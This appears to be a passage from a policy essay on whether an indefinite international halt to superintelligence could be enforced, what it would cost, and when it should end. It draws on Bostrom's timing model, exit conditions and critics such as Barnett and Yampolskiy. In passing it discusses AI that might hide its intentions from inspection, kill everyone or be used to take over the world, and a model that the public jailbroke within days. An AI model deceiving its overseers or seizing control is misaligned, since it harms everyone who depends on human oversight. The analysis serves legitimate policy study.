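Scher and colleagues mention two measures that could make the draft agreement harder to leave: chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, and switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres. They left both out to keep the agreement's demands modest. North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a government determined to leave may accept almost any sanction, so measures that remove its ability to build superintelligence would be more useful than the threat of punishment.

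### Would it take a police state?

Critics of a long halt argue that it would end in worldwide surveillance. The human brain uses less power than most light bulbs, so general intelligence does not inherently require a data centre. If methods and chips keep improving, ordinary people will one day be able to train dangerous AI at home, and governments will have to watch everyone who owns a computer. Some critics add that countries can't even eliminate tax havens, though a country gains far less from being a tax haven than it could from AI. On this view, only something like a world government could enforce the halt.

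MIRI shares the worry about watching home computers. In the online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it says everyone could stop without spyware on every machine "by acting soon." Governments can leave laptops alone as long as dangerous training still takes a large building full of specialised chips.

Alexander argues this at more length in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He compares Plan A's rules for chips with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register, keep records and admit inspectors, which is a nuisance for doctors and patients but has not led to a dictatorship. Hardly any private individuals would have to deal with the chip rules, because an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. He guesses that the rules would take chipmaking from an average level of regulation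 to one of the highest of any industry. He also points out that almost nobody noticed when the Trump administration introduced several similar checks on chip buyers in January 2026.

This is a good answer about chips, but Alexander was defending Plan A, under which training continues and companies have to publish their methods. A halt of decades would have to restrict methods, so officials would have to track people and ideas. A free society can interview 5,000 specialists, just as it already places heavy demands on people who work with nuclear secrets. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The less equipment a dangerous project needs, the more of these people a government would have to watch, so the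 number depends on the same rate of progress that weakens the limit on chips. Surveillance could stay narrow if the research restrictions worked, but governments would face growing pressure to widen it if they didn't.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse central control of chips and lists of researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently. To reduce the risk of government abuse, they suggest limiting the new powers to a narrow purpose, sharing control of them between countries and making their use public.

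The comparison is fair, but it is least convincing to the people most worried about surveillance, because many of them expect neither a misaligned superintelligence nor a single winner. They would rather have many competing AI companies than either a halt or a monopoly. The safeguards would also have to last as long as the halt, which would be a generation, and emergency powers often remain in place after the emergency ends.

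### "No"

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with their critics that a halt could not last forever. In a note to their book, their answer to the question *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* begins with "No." They think nobody can stop AI research completely, and that given enough time, researchers will find much more efficient methods or someone will defeat the ban. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they would oppose it even if it didn't, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

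The disagreement is therefore about how many years a halt could last before it failed or became oppressive. If restrictions on research cut threefold progress to a fifth of its speed, the limit on sixteen H100s would hold for about thirty-one years, just long enough for the fastest schedule for genetic enhancement, including five years for the enhanced researchers to work on alignment. If the restrictions only halved the speed, the limit would hold for less than thirteen years, and the oldest of those researchers would be about seven years old when it ended.

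## What would decades of waiting cost?

Even if governments could sustain a halt for decades, people would die during it whom a superintelligence might have saved. About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, roughly 1.2 billion would die during a twenty-year halt and nearly 1.9 billion during a thirty-year one. Whether those deaths count against a halt depends on what would have happened without one, since a superintelligence might have killed everyone instead.

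In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh the danger of building superintelligence against the danger of waiting. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who could die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe. The heart patient might gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but not by waiting too long.

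Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. He said in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong that he would not endorse this view as the whole of ethics. It is a useful test of the case for a long halt because it is the view least favourable to one.

### Now or never

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when

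(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Building superintelligence would raise people's life expectancy if the risk of it killing them were below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom says the 97% figure is only the threshold for a gain in life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading.

### When to launch

Governments can also wait and launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Suppose research removes a fraction *k* of the remaining risk each year. When the risk is *p*, another year of waiting makes the launch safer by about *k* × *p*. But each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that would have succeeded. That loss is about 0.025 × (1 − *p*). People now alive gain from waiting until the two amounts are equal. After a small correction for the value of an ordinary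 year of life, Bostrom's inputs give this rule:

launch when the risk reaches 0.0243 / (*k* + 0.025)

The table applies the rule to four cases. These are new calculations with Bostrom's inputs, not figures from his paper.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance that a person now alive survives to enjoy a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 69% | 14% |
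| 95% | 2% | 28 years | 54% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% | 22 years | 32% | 40% |
| 10% | 5% | None | 10% | 90% |

If superintelligence were launched immediately at 95% risk, each person would have only a 5% chance of surviving. Waiting for decades would therefore be much better for people now alive, even though around half of them would die before the launch.

For a risk that falls 1% a year, the rule and Bostrom's tables both give a wait of 14.3 years if the risk starts at 80% and 35.5 years if it starts at 99%. Bostrom also lists 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95%, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that this should be about 31.4 years.

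So even for someone who cares only about people now alive, a very high starting risk and slow progress justify halting for decades, though not until the launch is safe. In the first row, people launch when there is still a 69% chance that everyone dies, because by then another year of research would save fewer people than would die during that year. The 32% risk in the third row is below the 50% that Yudkowsky said he would accept, but far too high for the scientific consensus that MIRI wants.

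Most of the waits Bostrom calculates are shorter, typically under ten years. If the risk started at 95% and research halved it every year, the best wait would be under five years. If research made no progress, people would do better to launch immediately even at 95% risk, since a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 70 years on average. Long waits make sense only if research reduces the risk slowly, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

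In the model, 2.5% of people die every year. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die later. With a realistic death rate, fewer people would die in the early years of a halt, and many of the waits would be longer, probably by years rather than decades. The number of years of life that superintelligence would add matters mainly if it is small. Raising it from 1,400 to a million would change the 0.0243 in the rule only to 0.025. But if superintelligence added just 20 years, the waits in the second and third rows would grow to about 82 and 43 years.

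### How much is a distant century worth?

Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, expect life after superintelligence to be better, or value each extra year less the more years they already have. These are his results, in years:

| Version | From 50%, falling 1% a year | From 80%, falling 1% a year | From 95%, falling 1% a year | From 95%, falling 10% a year |
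|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | No wait | 14.3 | 31.4 | 15.5 |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 29.1 | 75.8 | 92.9 | 17.4 |
| Discounted, and later life twice as good | No wait | 27.1 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 4.4 | 31.7 | 46.3 | 14.1 |
| Discounted, and later life ten times as good | No wait | 0.2 | 17.3 | 10.2 |

Discounting has a large effect because most of the extra years of life would come far in the future. Without it, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. At 3% a year they are worth less than twice as much, so risking the years people already have to gain more becomes less attractive. Bostrom's longest waits last centuries, but only when the starting risk is high and falls by just 0.1% a year.

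He thinks it more realistic to assume that research would speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the actual system and use it as an assistant. He supposes that the risk would then fall by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. At these rates, if AGI were available today, the best pause would last at most 6.3 years, even if the risk started at 99%. He therefore advises moving quickly to AGI and pausing just before full deployment.

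Much of that result depends on Bostrom's assumption of an early burst of progress. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people can't safely keep such a system in a laboratory for six years while finding out whether it would try to kill them. Without the burst, the waits are the same as those in the table.

Waiting for more intelligent humans would instead mean little progress for decades and then, its supporters hope, a great deal. Suppose the risk stayed at today's level until enhanced researchers finished their work, then dropped to 10%. With Bostrom's inputs, a 30-year wait would be better than launching immediately if today's risk were above about 56%. The threshold would be 70% for a 47-year wait and 85% for an 80-year wait. MIRI's research leaders put the risk at over 90%, so by their estimate all three waits would be better than launching now. Launching after ten years of successful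 ordinary research might still be better than any of them.

### Who pays

People who are old or ill would lose the most from waiting. Applied to individuals, with a starting risk of 95% that falls 5% a year, the rule implies that someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about 28 years, and someone who expects to live another ten should want to wait about seven. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are bad now have less to lose from an early launch. He thinks the best launch date is therefore earlier if governments give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice require.

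Bostrom's model leaves out much of what people want for others. Many old people would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and that these preferences roughly cancel out. But old and young people also share a wish for humanity to continue after them, which doesn't cancel out.

One reader calculated how much longer people could wait if they had a little concern for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the best time to launch for people now alive is after eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years. The same sacrifice delays every launch in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. People who would give up half could wait at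 least 28 years in every case.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk of everyone dying could also be read as the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the now-or-never arithmetic would justify killing almost 97% of people if the rest lived for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous. The reader who objected argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the statistics match, and that his simplest model ignores fairness. His answer is reasonable, but it means that governments can't decide when to launch from life expectancy alone.

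Others objected that the 1,400 years might go only to the rich, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in a condition worse than death. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he could die before ageing is cured if AI is halted for decades, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

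### Making the wait cheaper

Supporters of a long halt can also try to reduce the number of deaths during it. MIRI's draft treaty would allow specialised AI for medicine, and better medicine would justify a longer wait. If people now alive had an average of 80 years left instead of 40, the 22-year wait in the first table would become 32 years. In a more extreme example from Bostrom, people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in fifty years, since most people now alive could expect to see it.

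A critic complained that Bostrom admits progress against ageing without superintelligence would change his conclusions, but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom answered that such progress has so far been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late. A halt at today's level would forgo whatever a more capable general AI could add to medical research. The size of that loss depends on how far narrow systems can get on their own, which nobody knows.

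Several readers suggested *cryonics*, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, a person who dies during a halt could still be revived after superintelligence is launched. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but almost nobody uses them.

### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much is lost through delay if everyone who might ever live counts equally. An advanced civilisation could settle much of the universe and support an enormous number of happy people, so each year of delay loses a vast number of good lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom advised utilitarians to maximise safety rather than speed, because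 he concluded that reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects) by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The two papers reach such different answers because they count different people. Someone who thinks creating a happy person matters much less than saving a living one will reject a delay of millions of years. But if we give future people even a small fraction of the weight of present ones, the harm from a few decades of delay is still tiny compared with the harm from extinction.

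But the 2003 argument doesn't settle how long to wait, because humanity could also go extinct while waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching with the other risks that build up during the wait. If other dangers have a yearly chance *b* of ending humanity, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to *b* / (*k* + *b*). The table applies this rule to invented values of *b* and shows the results next to the waits for people now alive.

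| Starting risk and yearly fall | People now alive only | All generations, other dangers 0.1% a year | All generations, other dangers 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, falling 1% | 31 years | 235 years | 64 years |
| 95%, falling 2% | 28 years | 150 years | 52 years |
| 95%, falling 5% | 22 years | 78 years | 35 years |
| 50%, falling 5% | 9 years | 65 years | 22 years |
| 10%, falling 5% | No wait | 33 years | No wait |

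The last row matters most for the wider debate because even someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, far below MIRI's estimate, should want a halt of about 33 years if they care about all future generations and think other extinction risks are small. Binder, using different assumptions, was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. In the 0.1% column, people would launch at risks between about 2% and 9%, so even on this view they wouldn't wait until they were certain AI was safe.

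### Other dangers during a halt

For anyone who counts future generations, then, the harm done by a halt depends heavily on the size of the risks other than AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) put existential risk from everything except AI at a little under 10% over the next century, or about 0.1% a year. A LessWrong reader guessed 1% a year for nuclear war and similar disasters, but noted that they would set humanity back by centuries without ending it. Such a disaster would mostly harm people now alive, and would do far less damage to a future lasting billions of years.

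Those disasters therefore strengthen the case for hurrying mainly on the person-affecting view. An extra 1% yearly chance of dying in a war or pandemic would shorten the 22-year wait to about 17 years. Bostrom also warns that a pause would expose people for longer to the misuse of existing AI, without more advanced systems that might defend against it.

A halt would remove some dangers too. Bostrom expects that systems close to AGI could provoke a major war, fill the sky with autonomous drones or help more people make biological weapons. Stopping before anyone builds those systems would avoid much of this. Bostrom instead advises hurrying to AGI and pausing there, which would make the world wait when the danger is greatest. But a halt would be the more dangerous choice if enforcing it caused a war between nuclear powers, a risk Yudkowsky was prepared to accept.

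## What would have to be true before a halt ended?

Bostrom's calculations assume that somebody can tell how dangerous superintelligence still is and choose when to launch it. Under an indefinite halt, governments would have to make that judgement, and earlier treaties offer few models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found none with criteria for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most only include terms for a dissatisfied member to leave. Those terms are enough for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody plans to lift. But MIRI wants people to build superintelligence one day, so its halt needs criteria for ending.

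If governments set exit conditions that are too loose, the halt will end while a superintelligence would still kill everyone. Conditions that are too strict, or too vague for anyone to apply, could keep the halt going for generations after it has stopped being useful.

### The conditions on offer

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for ending MIRI's halt, and say the details are open to debate:

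- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent the misuse and spread of AI.
- A single project, under worldwide monitoring, develops AI with due caution.

Anyone could see whether the project existed, but controls on misuse are harder to judge, because a system can pass a demanding test and still fail once the public can use it. Finke describes a case where testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get forbidden answers out of a model, and none got it to answer all ten test questions. When anyone was allowed to try, several people succeeded within five days.

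A record of success in alignment would have to come from models no more capable than the halt allowed. It would be most convincing if researchers repeatedly predicted a new kind of model's behavior correctly before training it. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether the theory behind those predictions also applied to a system with a real chance of taking power.

The best-known pair of conditions comes from the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and the institute has since counted more than 71,000 signatures. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey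 Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

Neither condition sets a numerical threshold. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count, how many must agree, and how small a risk they must agree on. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. That is not a consensus that such AI would be safe. Consensus would be harder to judge later, if, say, 85% of experts were satisfied. Many of the best-informed experts would work for companies that stood to gain from ending the halt.

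Public support is easier to measure, at least in democracies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports the campaign's own polling, in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. But the public can stay unconvinced long after scientists are convinced. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 88% of American scientists thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, but only 37% of American adults agreed. A similar gap could prolong a halt for decades after the scientific condition was met. Many signatories would think this right, since everyone would bear the risk.

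PauseAI, a campaign group, wants development to resume when people can build "provably safe AI". In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, it also asks for a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. These standards differ, because experts could agree that a system was safe enough without anyone having proved it.

A proof of safety would be the clearest signal, but no one has come close to one for a frontier model. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly twenty person-years. Automated provers can shorten such work, but a frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights and no specification. Finke takes as representative of the field a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro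 to extract readable algorithms from a model's weights, then prove properties of those algorithms. Many AI developers consider this intractable.

Finke graded several types of condition for an agreement that limits training compute:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves national sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
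| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global development project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low |

No condition gets the top grade for both accuracy and ease of verification. Finke also expects companies to try to meet the letter of any test, and thinks opponents of AI might try to stop anyone from passing it. For example, if a halt could end only after some years without AI-related incidents, an opponent could cause an incident to prolong the halt.

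### More conditions, longer halts

These conditions are mainly about keeping AI under control and out of the wrong hands. Scher and colleagues expect that world leaders may also want solutions to mass unemployment, concentrated power and instability between states. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, a 2026 essay, adds the welfare of animals and AI systems, and the danger of building mistaken moral beliefs into a superintelligence. It argues that a single unsolved problem could ruin the future even if people solved all the others.

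If a halt can end only when several problems have been solved, it lasts until the last one is solved. Suppose a problem has a 5% chance of being solved in any given year. On average it takes 20 years to solve, and the chance of solving it within 20 years is 64%. If a halt depends on four such problems, and they are independent, it lasts about 41 years on average, and the chance that it ends within 20 years falls to 17%. Real problems are related, and better institutions would help with several at once, so requiring several solutions would probably lengthen a halt by less than this.

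Some of these problems also have no clear point at which they are solved. People have been writing constitutions for more than two thousand years without finding a permanent way to prevent the concentration of power. Governments could agree on institutions to control a superintelligence and check that they exist, but nobody could certify that they would keep working. Unemployment poses a similar problem. Finke suggests requiring each government to publish a plan for the effects of advanced AI. That would be easy to check, but governments could not test a plan for an economy with few jobs while the halt kept most people in work.

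One reply is that developers could align a superintelligence first and let it help with everything else. The 2026 essay rejects this because both ways of doing it have problems. If developers gave the superintelligence permanent values, they would have to settle the moral questions beforehand. If they instead made it *corrigible*, meaning that it follows the instructions of the people in charge and lets them change its goals, the first person to control it could use it to take over the world.

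One commenter proposed a middle way, in which the superintelligence would refuse to help anyone seize power but would let its values be changed through a legitimate process with many parties signing off. The essay's author answered that nobody knows how to build in one fixed rule and leave everything else open to correction. Another commenter thought that once alignment was solved, the rest would be an ordinary political struggle over who was present when the AI was switched on. The author expected power-hungry people to win that struggle. Both commenters had some sympathy for pausing anyway.

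If the middle way is possible, a halt need only last until governments have a process that people trust. That might take as long as building the IAEA did. Without the middle way, the halt would have to last until people knew what a superintelligence ought to value.

### The long reflection

Philosophers have imagined taking a very long time over that question. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. Humanity would first reach *existential security*, in which the risk of destroying its own future is low and stays low. It would then spend as long as it needed on the *long reflection*, working out what kind of future would be best. Only then would it try to bring that future about. Ordinary life would continue in the meantime, and only bold, irreversible choices would have to wait.

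William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, suggested in a 2018 interview that the reflection might last tens of thousands of years. He pictured people with far more intelligence and technology than we have, who held off from settling other stars until they knew what was valuable. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he wrote that a long reflection was unlikely and treated it as an ideal to approximate.

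Both philosophers place the long reflection after humanity has become safe, and MacAskill's version assumes technology well beyond today's. Critics of an indefinite halt sometimes cite these ideas as calls to stop AI for thousands of years, but the long reflection is a reason for a halt that long only if building a superintelligence would irreversibly settle the moral questions.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks this could happen by accident. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Dai originally saw three ways for AI to turn out well:

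- People solve the important problems first and program in the answers.
- They solve *metaphilosophy*, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and give AI that understanding.
- AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or uses simulated humans to do it.

Others suggested two more cases. People could stop technological progress after AI arrives but before they settle space, and take thousands or millions of years to think. Or AI systems could be corrigible, and enough of their users could care about philosophy to get the answers eventually. Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong in all five cases. In the comments, Dai said the reflection would fairly likely need at least a hundred years, but saw a significant chance that the problems would turn out to be easier.

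The alignment researcher Rohin Shah was most hopeful about corrigible AI, which could help its overseers with philosophy as with anything else. Dai replied that AI might speed up technology much more than philosophy, because customers will pay for technical skill and nobody has a reliable way to train philosophical skill, so people would face harder choices without being any wiser. Shah suspected that the gap between technology and philosophy might narrow instead, since humans are only just capable of philosophy and AI would have more room to improve on them.

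Training an AI to do philosophy is difficult. An AI can practise mathematics against a proof checker, but *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out that people do not know how to judge the quality of philosophical work. Forethought is more optimistic. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, it gives roughly 60% odds that the world could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but it does not estimate when such AIs might arrive.

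Dai later identified another difficulty in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. Philosophers do not agree on what values are, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about it. But an AI that is uncertain whether human values are the right ones may not be fully committed to serving them. Dai calls philosophical difficulty "an additional reason to pause/stop AI" and is puzzled that so few philosophers make the same argument. When Dai asked some of them, one answered that many philosophers who work on AI safety would love a pause but think it useless to call for one.

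If a halt could end only once moral philosophers agreed, it would probably never end. In a 2020 survey, roughly a third of professional philosophers supported each of the three main theories of ethics, after more than two thousand years of argument. Agreement might not be enough either, since most moral philosophers already condemn factory farming and it continues. Dai would use a pause for the more modest aims of working on metaphilosophy and making AI better at philosophy. Progress on either would be hard to measure, but neither requires everyone to agree about ethics first.

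### If nobody can ever control a superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks researchers are looking for a way to control superintelligence when none exists. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that people could control a superintelligence only if they could understand its decisions, predict them and verify its code, and that each of these has limits that more research will not remove.

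He illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. A car under the passenger's direct control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible one waits for a safe place. A still more capable one guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. The most capable decides, unasked, that the passenger would benefit from a visit to the gym. The passenger gets better decisions at each step but has less control over them.

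Yampolskiy also compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The superintelligence would have to work forever without a fatal mistake, through every change to its own code. If some chance of disaster remains each year, disaster will eventually come.

Rice's theorem, the 1953 result behind the claim about verification, shows that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. But engineers don't need such a method, because they can choose to build only programs that they can verify. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal depends on this. The argument about perpetual safety also has a gap, because disaster is certain only if the yearly risk stays high enough for long enough. If the chance of disaster were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never exceed 2%.

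Yampolskiy's car example is a better argument against control than against alignment. A passenger who doesn't control the car loses nothing important if it takes him to the gym and he wanted to go there. MIRI hopes for a superintelligence that wants what people would want, and Yampolskiy has not proved this impossible, but he has given good reasons to doubt that anyone could be certain of having built one.

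If he is right, no exit condition based on control could be met, and an indefinite halt would in effect be a permanent ban. Anyone sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone should welcome every extra year before it arrives. But even MIRI does not think a halt could last forever, so a ban might only postpone the disaster. A treaty could not guarantee a permanent ban either, because, as Finke notes, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the members of any treaty end it if they all consent.

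### Could a temporary halt become permanent by accident?

Matthew Barnett, who worked at Epoch AI (not the Peter Barnett who studies enforcement at MIRI), fears that governments would make a halt permanent without meaning to. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date.

He described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could adopt a short pause and keep extending it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. He compared this last route to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

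Barnett expected a halt to be extended by default because the proof required to end it would be hard to provide. People fear that an AI might hide its intentions even from close inspection. Governments might therefore demand proof that a new system is not doing this, and Barnett doubted that anyone could supply it in decades, "or perhaps even centuries".

A longer halt would also be more frightening to end. Like Belrose, Barnett expected unused computing power to build up during a halt and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Governments would expect this jump and extend the halt, which would make the next decision even harder. Barnett argued that each extra year of safety research would achieve less than the one before, while the losses from delay kept growing. Over centuries, people might come to regard a world without technological progress as natural and good, until some other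 disaster killed them. He did not think this last outcome likely, but found it odd that the people who care most about humanity's long-term future would risk it.

The argument about unused computing power is strongest if the whole halt ends on one day. Governments could instead lift it in stages, as Finke envisages. If they started from MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and raised it tenfold every two years, the limit would pass the largest training runs of 2025 after six years. Inspectors could study the new models at each stage and stop the increases if they found something alarming. The unused chips would still be a temptation to cheat, which is one reason MIRI and PauseAI also want to restrict hardware improvements.

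A different reply to Barnett, from a supporter of a moratorium, was that experts might conclude that certain kinds of AI were safe, and governments could allow those while keeping the rest illegal, perhaps forever. This kind of halt would be selective, like the rules for nuclear technology, under which countries run power stations but do not test bombs.

Barnett's comparison with human cloning is also weak, because companies, investors and armies would press much harder to end a halt on AI. But the biologists who quickly ended their moratorium on recombinant DNA knew what precautions to take, and AI researchers have no comparable list of precautions. Barnett's fear is therefore most realistic if alignment research stalls, in which case many people would want the halt to continue anyway.

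### Does MIRI have an exit plan?

Some supporters of Plan A complain that MIRI's agreement has no exit plan. A supporter of a shutdown replied that the agreement creates an international body that can change the rules and could judge *safety cases* as they came in. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The supporter thought anything more specific would be guesswork now, and that people who knew more should decide later.

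Regulators have long experience with safety cases, some of it bad. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, which killed 167 people. But in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Officials who had spent years with well-behaved AI could easily make the same mistake.

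A panel that judges applications one at a time also has to be right every time. Suppose it approves 1% of the fatal designs it sees, and receives two fatal designs a year. The chance that it approves at least one within thirty years is about 45%. It could reduce this risk by requiring several independent reviews, or by refusing any design that relied on an argument it had already rejected.

MIRI's draft has a procedure for leaving the halt but no standard for when to use it. To relax the halt, its technical body can change the details of the training limits, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, which makes any larger change itself. Scher and colleagues also sketch two final stages, in which the world works on the obstacles to a safe superintelligence and then builds one.

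The Plan A supporter's deeper complaint was that the draft does too little to produce good safety cases, because its limits would slow research on more capable models. This is another form of the old disagreement about experiments, which more detailed exit conditions would not settle.

Others think it is a mistake to argue now about how a halt should end. *What happens after we stop AI* compares the situation to a house fire, which people should put out before they discuss when to use the stove again. It proposes using the halt for technical research and for social reforms, including better ways of making decisions together and a right to talk to a human when dealing with a large organisation. Putting off the argument about exits makes sense for campaigners, who need allies with different hopes for AI, but governments may be harder to persuade. Finke notes that some people see the lack of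 agreement about exits as an obstacle to any treaty, and thinks states will want a plausible way out in case they change their minds about the risk.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Under MIRI's draft, the halt would stay in force if members disagreed. For anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger, Finke's version is riskier, because two governments that could not agree on whether superintelligence was safe would be free to build it once the agreement ended. MIRI's draft could meet part of Barnett's objection without that risk if members used each review conference to publish what evidence would persuade them to raise the limits.
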